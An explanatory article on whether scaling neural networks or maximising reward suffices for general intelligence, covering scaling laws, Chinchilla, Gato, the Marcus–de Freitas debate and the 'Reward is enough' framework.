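# Is scale enough, or reward enough, for general intelligence? The claims and the counterarguments

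## What the two claims say and where they came from

"Scale is all you need" and "reward is enough" are short names for two claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do about as wide a range of things as a person can. The scale claim is that researchers already have the right kind of learning system, and that a larger version with more data and computing power will reach AGI. The reward claim is that a system that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can will, in a rich enough environment, develop every ability we call intelligent. Both claims took shape between 2019 and 2021, during the rise of large neural networks. They partly conflict, because in 2020 "scaling" mostly meant training on a fixed collection of human writing, and the four researchers who put forward the reward claim doubted that any such collection would be enough.

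### The basic terms

A neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. A network that sorts photographs takes in the brightness of every pixel and produces a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A training program sets them by running the network on examples (the training data), measuring the error in its answers (the loss), and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this many times. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, gives the figure for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations.

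A language model is a network that predicts text. Given the words "the cat jumped on the", it assigns a probability to everything that might come next (the example is from *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024). Pretraining means training a model to make such predictions on a very large, fixed body of mostly human-made data. The resulting model, before any later training, is called a base model.

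For text, the loss is the average of −log₂ *p* bits per character, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the character that actually came next. Even odds give a loss of 1 bit, and a one-in-256 guess gives 8. Branwen describes what a model learns as its loss falls from 8 bits per character, the level of blind guessing. The loss is about 5 bits once the model has learned how common each letter is, and 3 or 4 once it has learned which words exist. At around 2 bits, whole sentences begin to make sense. People guessing the next character get to roughly 0.7 bits.

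Reinforcement learning works without an answer key. The learner acts, observes what happens, and receives a reward, a single number that shows how well it did. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) writes the reward for a task *g* as $r_g(s_t, a_t)$, a function of the state of the world *s* and the action *a* at time *t*, and gives the example of a robot whose reward may include task success, time, energy use or safety. A designer might award a robot arm 10 points for setting a cup on a shelf, deduct 1 for every second and deduct 20 for a broken cup. Training then searches for the policy, the rule that picks an action from what the learner has observed, with the highest expected total:

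$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_g(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Nobody has to tell the arm how to grip.

General intelligence is the hardest of these terms to define. In this debate it usually means the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals in varied settings, at about human level or above. *Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the core of this definition from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who wrote of an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It also cites François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start. A machine that had laboriously learned a thousand separate skills could seem fairly intelligent by the first standard but rather unintelligent by Chollet's. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, calls the question of whether scaling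 will lead to AGI "probably ill-conceived" because he finds the concept of general intelligence meaningless.

### The claims in their holders' words

Branwen gave the scale claim its best-known wording, that intelligence is "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at a scale that was then out of reach. Branwen called the full version the strong scaling hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture they can enlarge freely, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data.

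Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish this from a weak scaling hypothesis, on which a model's error on unseen data falls along a power law as compute grows. (A power law has the form *y* = *axᵏ*; here *k* is negative, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion.) The weak hypothesis is only about error, so it could be true and the strong one false if the error kept shrinking but the abilities people care about never appeared. Branwen used "weak scaling hypothesis" for a different view, which he ascribed to the laboratory DeepMind in 2020, that AGI will need a set of distinct algorithms, found one by one, each of which can then be scaled up.

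The reward claim comes from David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, in their 2021 paper "Reward is enough". They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as "subserving the maximisation of ...". On this view, an agent has sight, memory, language and other abilities because they help it get reward. They also conjectured that powerful reinforcement learning agents could be a solution to AGI.

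Readers easily confuse this claim with Sutton's earlier reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be expressed as maximising expected cumulative reward. "Reward is enough" is a thesis about where abilities come from, so someone could accept the earlier hypothesis about goals and still doubt that pursuing reward would ever produce language.

### How the claims arose

Both claims owe something to Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson*, published on 13 March 2019, he reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He named two such methods, search and learning. He criticized researchers for building their own knowledge into their programs, but he did not write that scale is enough. Many readers took that message from the essay anyway. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) traces the popular belief that scale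 is all you need to the essay, and leaves open whether the misinterpretation was Sutton's or his readers'.

A scaling law is an empirical formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin credit the first ones to Hestness and colleagues in 2017, but a January 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made them famous. On 28 May 2020 OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and much the same design. It could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Across 42 benchmarks, the paper found that scores rose faster with model size when the prompt contained such examples than when it contained none.

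Branwen's essay has the same date as the GPT-3 paper, though he kept adding to it. In it he complained that researchers had shown remarkably little interest in GPT-3. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he mocked a new mood in which everyone found it boringly obvious that larger models do better. "Reward is enough" appeared between the two, in 2021.

The slogan has a separate history. It is modeled on "Attention Is All You Need", the June 2017 paper in which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and most later language models. That title echoes the Beatles' 1967 song "All You Need Is Love". It made the narrow technical point that a translation network could use only the mechanism called attention, without the recurrent and convolutional parts that others relied on. Titles that imitated it made broader claims. Alyakin (2025),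 in *"All You Need" is Not All You Need for a Paper Title*, counted 717 preprints with "all you need" in the title by December 2025, 200 of them from that year. A few are older than the transformer, and the earliest is a particle physics paper from 2009.

The earliest uses of "scale is all you need" with a traceable date are on a sweatshirt and in a podcast interview, both at least half joking, though someone may well have used the phrase before. In the interview, The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, the host describes Caballero, a master's student at the Montreal institute Mila, as well known for publicising a sweatshirt with the words "scale is all you need, AGI is coming". Caballero credits the shirt to Jordi Armengol-Estapé, an intern at Mila, and says a colleague then sold copies to fund more scaling, including more than ten to the AI company Anthropic. The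 two men discuss the models DALL-E 2, Chinchilla and PaLM as recent news, which dates the interview to spring 2022 and the shirt to somewhat earlier.

### Gato and "The Game is Over"

The serious version arrived that same May with DeepMind's Gato. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, describe a single transformer of about 1.2 billion parameters that plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. They converted all the data, from words to the torques in the arm's joints, into one kind of sequence and trained the network to predict the next piece of text or the next action. For the control tasks, Gato mostly imitated recordings of specialist agents that had been trained with reinforcement learning, which Gato itself did not use.

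"A Generalist Agent" hypothesizes that an agent that can do many tasks, and learn more of them with little extra data, "can be obtained through scaling data, compute and model parameters", as long as engineers keep broadening its training data.

The evidence for this was mixed. Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. When the team compared networks of 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, the larger ones did better after training on the same amount of data. But the comparison covered only three sizes, and only tasks that all three had been trained on. To test Gato on new tasks, the team held back four, pretrained the 364-million-parameter version without them, and then trained it further on a limited number of demonstrations of each. On two tasks, pretraining on all the data helped most. On a third, pretraining on data from the same family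 of tasks was enough. On the fourth, an Atari boxing game, a network without pretraining seemed to do better than any pretrained one. A robot experiment with the full-sized model was more encouraging. Gato's training data only showed red blocks being stacked on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time, against 0.5 per cent for a network without pretraining.

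One practitioner, in *Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI* (2022), thought the scaling curve was unimportant because anything worth doing by then improved with scale. To this practitioner, the important question was whether a generalist would ever be a better choice than training a small specialist for each job, which was cheaper.

An opinion writer likened Gato to "a video game console that can store 600 different games". Nando de Freitas, a senior author of the Gato paper, replied on Twitter on 14 May 2022. The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reproduces his thread. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" he wrote. He said the remaining problems were making the models bigger, safer, faster and more compute-efficient, and giving them smarter memory, more modalities and "innovative data". Solving these problems, he argued, would deliver AGI. He thought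 this required research, such as the work on S4, a technique for longer memory, but not "philosophy about symbols".

That last remark concerned the life's work of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants AI to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Marcus had published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" that March, and he replied at once in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, naming the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles". He admitted that the name was not entirely fair, because de Freitas knew that just making the models larger would not be enough. Marcus also quotes Murray Shanahan, a DeepMind researcher who disagreed with de Freitas and saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scaling alone would reach human-level generalisation.

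### After 2022

Reasoning models combined the methods behind the two claims. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Each company took a pretrained language model and trained it further by reinforcement learning, largely on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI reported that o1 improved with more of this training and with more test-time compute, the computation a model uses to reason before it answers. Supporters of reward could point to the reinforcement learning, and supporters of scale could point to the pretrained model and the two new quantities to increase.

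Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, called "scale is all you need" the motto of a movement and judged that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. He granted that test-time compute would help on some kinds of problems but doubted that it would be enough. At the end of that year, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he declared the slogan finished. He counted Sutton, whose essay had done much to start it, among the doubters at the field's largest conference.

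People also founded companies based on the competing answers. Former OpenAI staff, including Kaplan, started Anthropic in 2021 with a strong belief in scaling. Around the turn of 2026, Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which relies on reinforcement learning from experience. At about the same time, Yann LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs. The company is based on the view that machines need world models, which are internal models that predict how the world will change, and that larger language models will not provide them.

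### Four meanings of "enough"

Much of the disagreement is over what "enough" means. In the weakest sense, it means enough in principle, given unlimited resources. The standard example is Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, favours the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is supremely intelligent in theory, but no computer could run it. Branwen raised such algorithms as a doubt about his own case, asking why predicting text should be different from the many methods that solve AI "in some theoretical sense" but need computers bigger than the universe.

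A more useful claim is that scale or reward is enough with resources the world can supply. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* shows how much these two meanings differ. Suppose that more data and compute would eventually turn a language model into an AGI. That would matter a great deal if it took one more order of magnitude, a tenfold increase, but it would have no practical importance if it took a hundred orders of magnitude, a 1 with a hundred zeros after it.

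Estimates of how much text is available for training also change. In the Inside View interview, Caballero relayed Kaplan's guess that the best-placed organisation could collect between 500 billion and 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. That range runs from less than twice to about thirty times the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which is above the top of Kaplan's range.

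Others, including de Freitas, mean that no new idea is necessary. This claim is vague because it depends on what counts as an idea. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists conditions that must hold for scaling to work at all. The data must contain an almost continuous supply of harder and rarer patterns, the architecture must be able to express them, and the training procedure must stay stable. Training is often unstable with simpler optimisers, the rules for adjusting parameters, and the essay dates real scaling to the arrival of an optimiser called Adam. Adam and the transformer were both new ideas, so defenders of the scale claim tend to say "no *fundamentally* new idea". De Freitas could therefore count S4 as scaling, where a critic might have called it a new architecture.

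Finally, "enough" can mean enough to explain intelligence, rather than enough to build it. Natural selection explains why birds have wings, but that explanation gives an aircraft engineer very little to work with. The central hypothesis of "Reward is enough" is an explanation of this kind. The paper offers no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need, so the objection that reinforcement learning takes too many trials does not weaken the hypothesis, though it does count against the paper's further conjecture about building AGI.

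People who mean different things by "enough" can argue for years without addressing each other's claims. In late 2022, Marcus returned to de Freitas's post and described ways scaling might fail. The world might not have enough data or compute. For compute, he cited an estimate that scaling up to master one popular set of benchmarks would take over a quarter of the United States' annual electricity. But de Freitas had claimed that AI needed no change of paradigm. These objections concern supply, and a paradigm can be sound even if the resources to scale it are lacking.

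Marcus replied that a shortage would itself force a real paradigm shift. But De Freitas had already listed efficient compute and innovative data among the problems of scaling, so he would have seen a cure for the shortage as scaling. On this point they disagreed mostly about what to call the outcome. Marcus's remaining objection, that some important tasks might not improve with scale at all, directly challenges De Freitas's claim because it can be tested with a larger model.

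## The case that scale is enough

The case for scale begins with a pattern in the history of AI. In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton observed that the price of computation had fallen exponentially for decades, yet most researchers worked as if their machines would never get faster. On a fixed machine, about the only way to improve a program is to put more human knowledge into it. This helps for a few years, but over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and simpler methods that can use it overtake the handcrafted ones.

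His examples come from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. In Go, researchers spent years trying to use human knowledge to avoid search. Success came some 20 years later than in chess, when they combined large-scale search with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns how promising each position is. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation. In vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and other hand-chosen features, but deep networks made that work obsolete.

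Sutton also argued that the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space and objects, are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods a machine needs to discover them for itself.

Sutton's history is limited evidence that scale is enough. He chose four cases in which the general method won and did not look for any in which it lost. Even in his vision example, the winning networks rely on some human insight. They use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears in a photograph. The history is a good reason to favor methods that can use more computation, but it doesn't show that such methods will reach general intelligence. To show that, advocates of scale need an argument about what a network learns as it grows.

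### What prediction could teach a network

Branwen argued in his 2020 essay that people use logic, memory, and knowledge of causality and other people when they write, so their writing is full of traces of these things. He concluded that a network has to learn these things to predict the writing as well as possible.

A language model learns the easy regularities first, such as spelling and which words tend to appear together, because they turn up in nearly every sentence. After that, it can reduce its error further only on the hard cases.

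Those cases contribute very little to the average error. Branwen's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things like ice cream". Any reader notices the wrong pronoun, but a model that always gets such pronouns right scores less than 0.02 bits per character better than one that guesses. If a man is alive in a story and is referred to as dead ten sentences later, the mistake adds ten-thousandths of a bit or less. Branwen put the gap between the models of 2020 and human readers at a little over 0.4 bits per character. He argued that this gap contained everything the models still lacked, from knowing that ice cream in a freezer won't melt to following the schemes of a dozen dinner guests, and wrote that "the last bits are deepest". He compared this to everyday life, where nearly everyone picks up a mug equally well but people differ in a few rare decisions,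 and a single bad one can put them in jail.

Variety in the data matters because it makes shortcuts less effective. Branwen cites video game experiments in which agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others. Agents trained on thousands of levels began to cope with levels they had never seen.

### Why a larger network might generalise better

Branwen argues that larger networks favour simple solutions, even though their extra parameters leave more room to memorise the training data. On this account, a large network contains a huge number of overlapping smaller models. Many of these fit chance patterns in the data, but their errors differ and average out.

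Arithmetic shows how more training data might lead a network to learn a general method. Early in training, the network does better to memorise sums, because it can store tens of thousands of them in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up. But there are a million sums of two numbers below 1,000, and a hundred million of two numbers below 10,000, so a table of memorised sums eventually needs far more space than the procedure. With enough examples, the simplest model that predicts the sums is one that adds. Branwen thought that GPT-3's ability to pick up a new task from its prompt had arisen in the same way, since its training text contained so many small tasks that a general method of learning them took less space than a separate solution for each.

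He offered this as a suggestion on a question researchers were still debating. He also admitted that the argument about prediction had never convinced him on its own, because a network might need more text than exists, or spend all its capacity on facts and never learn to reason. He changed his mind because GPT-3's measured loss was about what had been forecast from the scaling laws.

### The scaling laws

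Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When data was plentiful, the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters followed

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N_c$ is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. The exponent was 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so a tenfold increase in well-spent compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes how such a law looks on a chart: if both axes are logarithmic, it is a straight line.

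Two other results from the paper encouraged believers in scale. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a narrower one with 48. And when a model improved on text like its training data, it improved about as much on other kinds, such as books and Wikipedia. Kaplan and colleagues found no sign of the trend flattening, though they noted that it would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

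Kaplan's team also wrongly recommended that developers with ten times the compute make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Laboratories followed this advice, building huge models and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, traced part of the mistake to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for every run and took readings partway through, when the rate was still too high. These readings made training on less data look worse than it was.

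Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models with schedules of the right length and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of compute as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher but over four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, over seven points more than Gopher.

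The team summarised its runs in a formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

*L* is the average loss per token after a model with *N* parameters has trained on *D* tokens. It is calculated with natural logarithms, so the figures aren't comparable with Branwen's bits per character. *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. For example, nobody can be sure how "My favourite colour is" will continue. *A*/*Nᵃ* is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and *B*/*Dᵇ* is the loss added by limited training. *A* and *B* set the size of these two terms, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. More scale can reduce only these two terms, which together make up the reducible part of the loss.

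The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they give

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

Suppose a laboratory uses ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so this requires a hundred times the compute. The penalties fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss to about 1.81. The reducible part of the loss halves, from 0.247 to 0.124, but the total drops by only 6 per cent. Chinchilla typically gives the correct next token a probability of 14 per cent. The larger model would give it 16 per cent, and the ideal predictor 18 per cent.

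Those constants contained an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points by reading the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. They found that Hoffmann's team had rounded one exponent too heavily and that its fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the team's lead authors confirmed. The original constants implied using about 70 tokens per parameter, even though Chinchilla used 20. The new constants imply about 20, which agrees with the Hoffmann team's other two methods.

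| | 2022 constants | 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal loss, *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Chinchilla's predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Reducible part | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Reducible part after 100 times the compute | 0.124 | 0.069 |

Chinchilla's main recommendation, to train on 20 tokens per parameter, has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds no meaningful difference in the result between three ways of counting the models' parameters, even though the counts differ by up to 15.2 per cent. The recommendation is also narrower than people often assume. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but many developers deliberately train a smaller model for much longer because it will be cheaper to run.

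The estimate of *E* is much less secure, because it comes from extending a curve far beyond any model that anyone had trained rather than from observation. The two sets of constants predict almost the same loss for Chinchilla, but the re-fit leaves over a third less loss for scale to remove.

### Why the laws might hold

It is risky to extrapolate a law that people have fitted to data but not explained, so the explanation for the power law matters to the claim that scale is enough. The popular explanation is that the power law comes from the training data. A few words are very common and most are rare, a pattern known as Zipf's law, and the same may be true of the skills that text requires. If a network learns the most common skills first, its remaining loss will also shrink along a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reviews this idea and questions whether the simplified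 models behind it represent the training of real language models.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer the most complete version so far, at least for the effect of data. A word helps to predict later words, but the correlation weakens with the distance *n* between them, roughly as *n*^−β. A network can use a correlation only if it stands out from the random noise in the training text. With *P* tokens of text the noise is about *P*^−1/2, so it takes four times as much text to detect a correlation half as strong. The distance over which the network can use earlier words therefore grows as *P*^1/(2β). Meanwhile, the more earlier words a reader can use, the less uncertain the next one is, and the remaining uncertainty falls towards its floor as *n*^−γ. Put together, these relations predict that

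$$L(P) - L_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss with unlimited data. The team measured γ at about 0.325 for a collection of simple machine-written stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. The predicted slopes closely matched those of small language models that they trained on the same texts, without any constants adjusted to make them fit. (They did need trained networks to estimate γ, so the prediction is not wholly independent of the thing predicted.) The theory assumes that a network quickly learns whatever lies within its usable distance, and the team expects this to fail for shallow networks. If it holds for large models too, it gives some precision to Branwen's picture, in which more data lets a network exploit more distant and subtler connections.

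Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents depend little on the data and come from three features of the networks. Language models turn their scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and as a model becomes nearly certain of its answers, the signal that corrects it fades. This makes the loss fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. Models also store more concepts than they have dimensions to keep them apart, so the concepts interfere, and the resulting error is inversely proportional to the network's width. The last part of the error is inversely proportional to depth, because the layers do similar work and average out one another's mistakes. Together, these effects imply that the reducible loss falls in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute, so halving it takes 2⁶ = 64 times as much compute.

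This also fits the Chinchilla data. But a theory can predict the right exponent for the wrong reason. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about the effect of width, for which the theory predicts an exponent of 1 and measurements on published models give 0.91. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026), which supports the softmax account, still describes the origins of the laws as debated. Training large models on very different kinds of text could help decide between the theories. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory implies that the exponent should change with the statistics of the text, while Liu and Gore's implies that it should stay at a third.

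### From falling loss to general intelligence

The scaling laws support only the weak hypothesis, that error falls predictably as resources grow. To reach the strong hypothesis, proponents need a premise that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis. It holds that a network cannot store all its training text, so it has to find a shorter description, and that the shortest good description of what people write would be a model of the world they write about. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led ...".

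Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find a gap between what statistical theory guarantees and what researchers infer from it. The theory offers guarantees about networks that find the "simplest" model of their data, in a technical sense of the word. Researchers then infer that this model must be something like a simulation of the world. Critics dispute whether the technical notion of simplicity is relevant to the guarantees.

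Perfect prediction might well require general intelligence, but no one will train a perfect predictor, so the case for scale also depends on how far the loss must fall. In the worked example, a hundredfold increase in compute raised the typical probability of the right token from 14 to 16 per cent. Proponents of scale think those two points could reflect a great deal of reasoning, because the last improvements in prediction require the most of it. But the loss is an average over all tokens, so a network could achieve the same reduction by memorising obscure facts, such as the names of minor footballers. Only tests of what the models can do will show whether they have learned to reason or memorised more facts.

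Chinchilla was early evidence for the premise, since it used the same compute as Gopher but did better at both prediction and exams. Much broader evidence appeared in late 2026, when the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic released internal measurements of pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, discusses OpenAI's figures for how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, predict unseen code, and finds no plateau. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that as loss has fallen, models have improved at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

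The compression hypothesis predicts this relationship, which now holds across several generations of the largest models, but it is still a correlation. Later models also had more and better training after pretraining, which would have raised their scores anyway. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

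### What now counts as scale

The o3 result might be awkward for defenders of the 2020 version of the claim, because the improvement did not come from better prediction of human text. Laboratories mostly treat it as another success for scale, which they now take to include reinforcement learning and test-time compute as well as pretraining.

Dario Amodei, a co-author of the Kaplan paper who now runs Anthropic, says he meant something this broad all along. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. He said he had argued in it that clever new methods matter very little and that only about seven things matter much. Four are the amount of compute, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. Another is an objective that can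 keep improving as everything else grows, such as predicting text or reaching a goal through reinforcement learning. The remaining two concern numerical stability, which keeps the computation flowing smoothly through a very large network.

Patel objected that the old hypothesis was based on published curves, but nobody had published a scaling law for reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that the pattern was the same. He said other companies had reported that scores on mathematics contests rise log-linearly with training, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. He said Anthropic saw this on a wide variety of tasks, but he gave no figures for them.

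He also expects reinforcement learning to generalise as pretraining did. GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the web, could do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, it could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, in effect performing a crude linear regression. In Amodei's view, reinforcement learning started similarly narrowly, with contest mathematics, and is now broadening through code to many other tasks.

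Patel asked Amodei about a criticism he associated with Sutton, that a system which really learned as people do would not need so much special training to use a spreadsheet. Amodei agreed that this was a puzzle, since models need trillions of words and people don't. He tentatively suggested that a network starts out blank, while a human brain comes with structure from evolution, so pretraining may supply some of what people get from evolution as well as some of what they learn in childhood. He guessed that the puzzle would probably not matter in practice.

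There is also a version of the scale claim for test-time compute. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes two kinds of model. Some benefit from more reasoning only up to the amount they used per task in training, while others keep improving past that point. Tillman thinks some recent models are of the second kind. If so, this matters for the scale claim because a developer could get better results than any that occurred in training just by letting the model work for longer. There is a precedent in Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", where one of the two general methods is search, which also uses computation on the problem at hand.

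The broadest measure of scale includes better algorithms. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The product is about 11, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". This method is reasonable for forecasting, since an algorithm that needs a third of the operations has the same effect as three times the hardware. But it makes the debate harder to follow, because new ideas are counted as more scale. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains to many small improvements, which fits the view that no fundamentally new idea is necessary.

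An idea's contribution also can't always be separated from that of scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. His example is the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Using invented numbers, he supposes that it might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. In that case, neither the idea nor the compute would have achieved much alone.

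### Can the claim fail?

If scale can mean more text, more trial and error, longer reasoning or better algorithms, critics may fairly ask what result would count against it. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin made a similar complaint in 2024, before the term had widened this far. They accept that the weak hypothesis is testable, because the loss could stop falling along a power law. They argue that the strong hypothesis is not testable, because its supporters predict that new abilities will emerge but not which ones or when. Branwen's essay supports their argument. He projected that up to a thousandfold more compute would cut GPT-3's loss by nearly another 30 per cent, asked what abilities this would bring, and answered "I don't know".

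Part of this problem may come from how researchers score the tests. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that some apparently sudden abilities look gradual under a different measure. For example, a model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time will get the whole answer right about 3 per cent of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises steadily to 90 per cent, its accuracy on whole answers jumps to 59 per cent. Schaeffer's finding is usually taken as a criticism of the excitement about emergence, but supporters of scale could also use it to make their claim testable, by forecasting the gradual measure and publishing the forecast before training the model.

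Critics are only partly right that supporters changed their claim after the fact. In the 2020 essay, Branwen already imagined a much larger transformer, trained on text, video and robotics data, at the core of a reinforcement learning agent that would practise thousands of tasks, including coding. This is broadly what the laboratories went on to build. Amodei's list is also testable. He would have been wrong that cleverness hardly matters if progress came to depend on hand-built symbolic rules, or on a learning method that no amount of compute would have made unnecessary.

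The weak point of Amodei's list is the "objective function that can scale to the moon". Almost any new training method has an objective, and if the method works, a supporter can say that its objective was one of the scalable kind. A claim this flexible needs dates to be testable, and Amodei did give some. In the interview, he put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 per cent. He expected AI to do software engineering from start to finish in one or two years, so people can check that forecast by early 2028.

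## The case that reward is enough

Amodei treats reinforcement learning as one of several ways to use more compute. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) gave it a much larger role in *Reward is enough*. They began by asking what could drive animals and people to develop so many abilities, including seeing, remembering, planning, talking and dealing with one another.

AI researchers had mostly studied these abilities separately and given each its own goal, such as naming the objects in a photograph or parsing sentences. The resulting programs became good at their jobs, but researchers had not solved the problem of combining them into one intelligent system. "Reward is enough" proposed that a single goal, getting as much reward as possible, could account for all the abilities together if the agent pursued it in a complicated enough world.

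### Agent, environment and reward

The authors divide any such situation into two systems that act on each other. At time *t* the agent receives an observation $O_t$ and chooses an action $A_t$, and the environment responds with the next observation:

$$A_t = \alpha(H_t), \qquad O_{t+1} = \varepsilon(H_t, A_t, \eta_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is the history of everything the agent has observed and done so far, α is the agent's way of choosing, ε is the environment's way of responding, and $\eta_t$ is a source of randomness. The agent is only the part that makes decisions. Everything else belongs to the environment, including other agents and the agent's own body. So learning to climb and learning to fool a rival are the same kind of problem for a squirrel: in both cases it has to find out how its environment responds to its actions.

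The agent receives the reward $R_t$ as one of its observations. It tries to maximise its reward over time, which can be measured as a plain sum, an average per step, or a discounted sum. Discounting multiplies a reward's value by a number γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 10 that comes a hundred steps from now counts as about 3.7.

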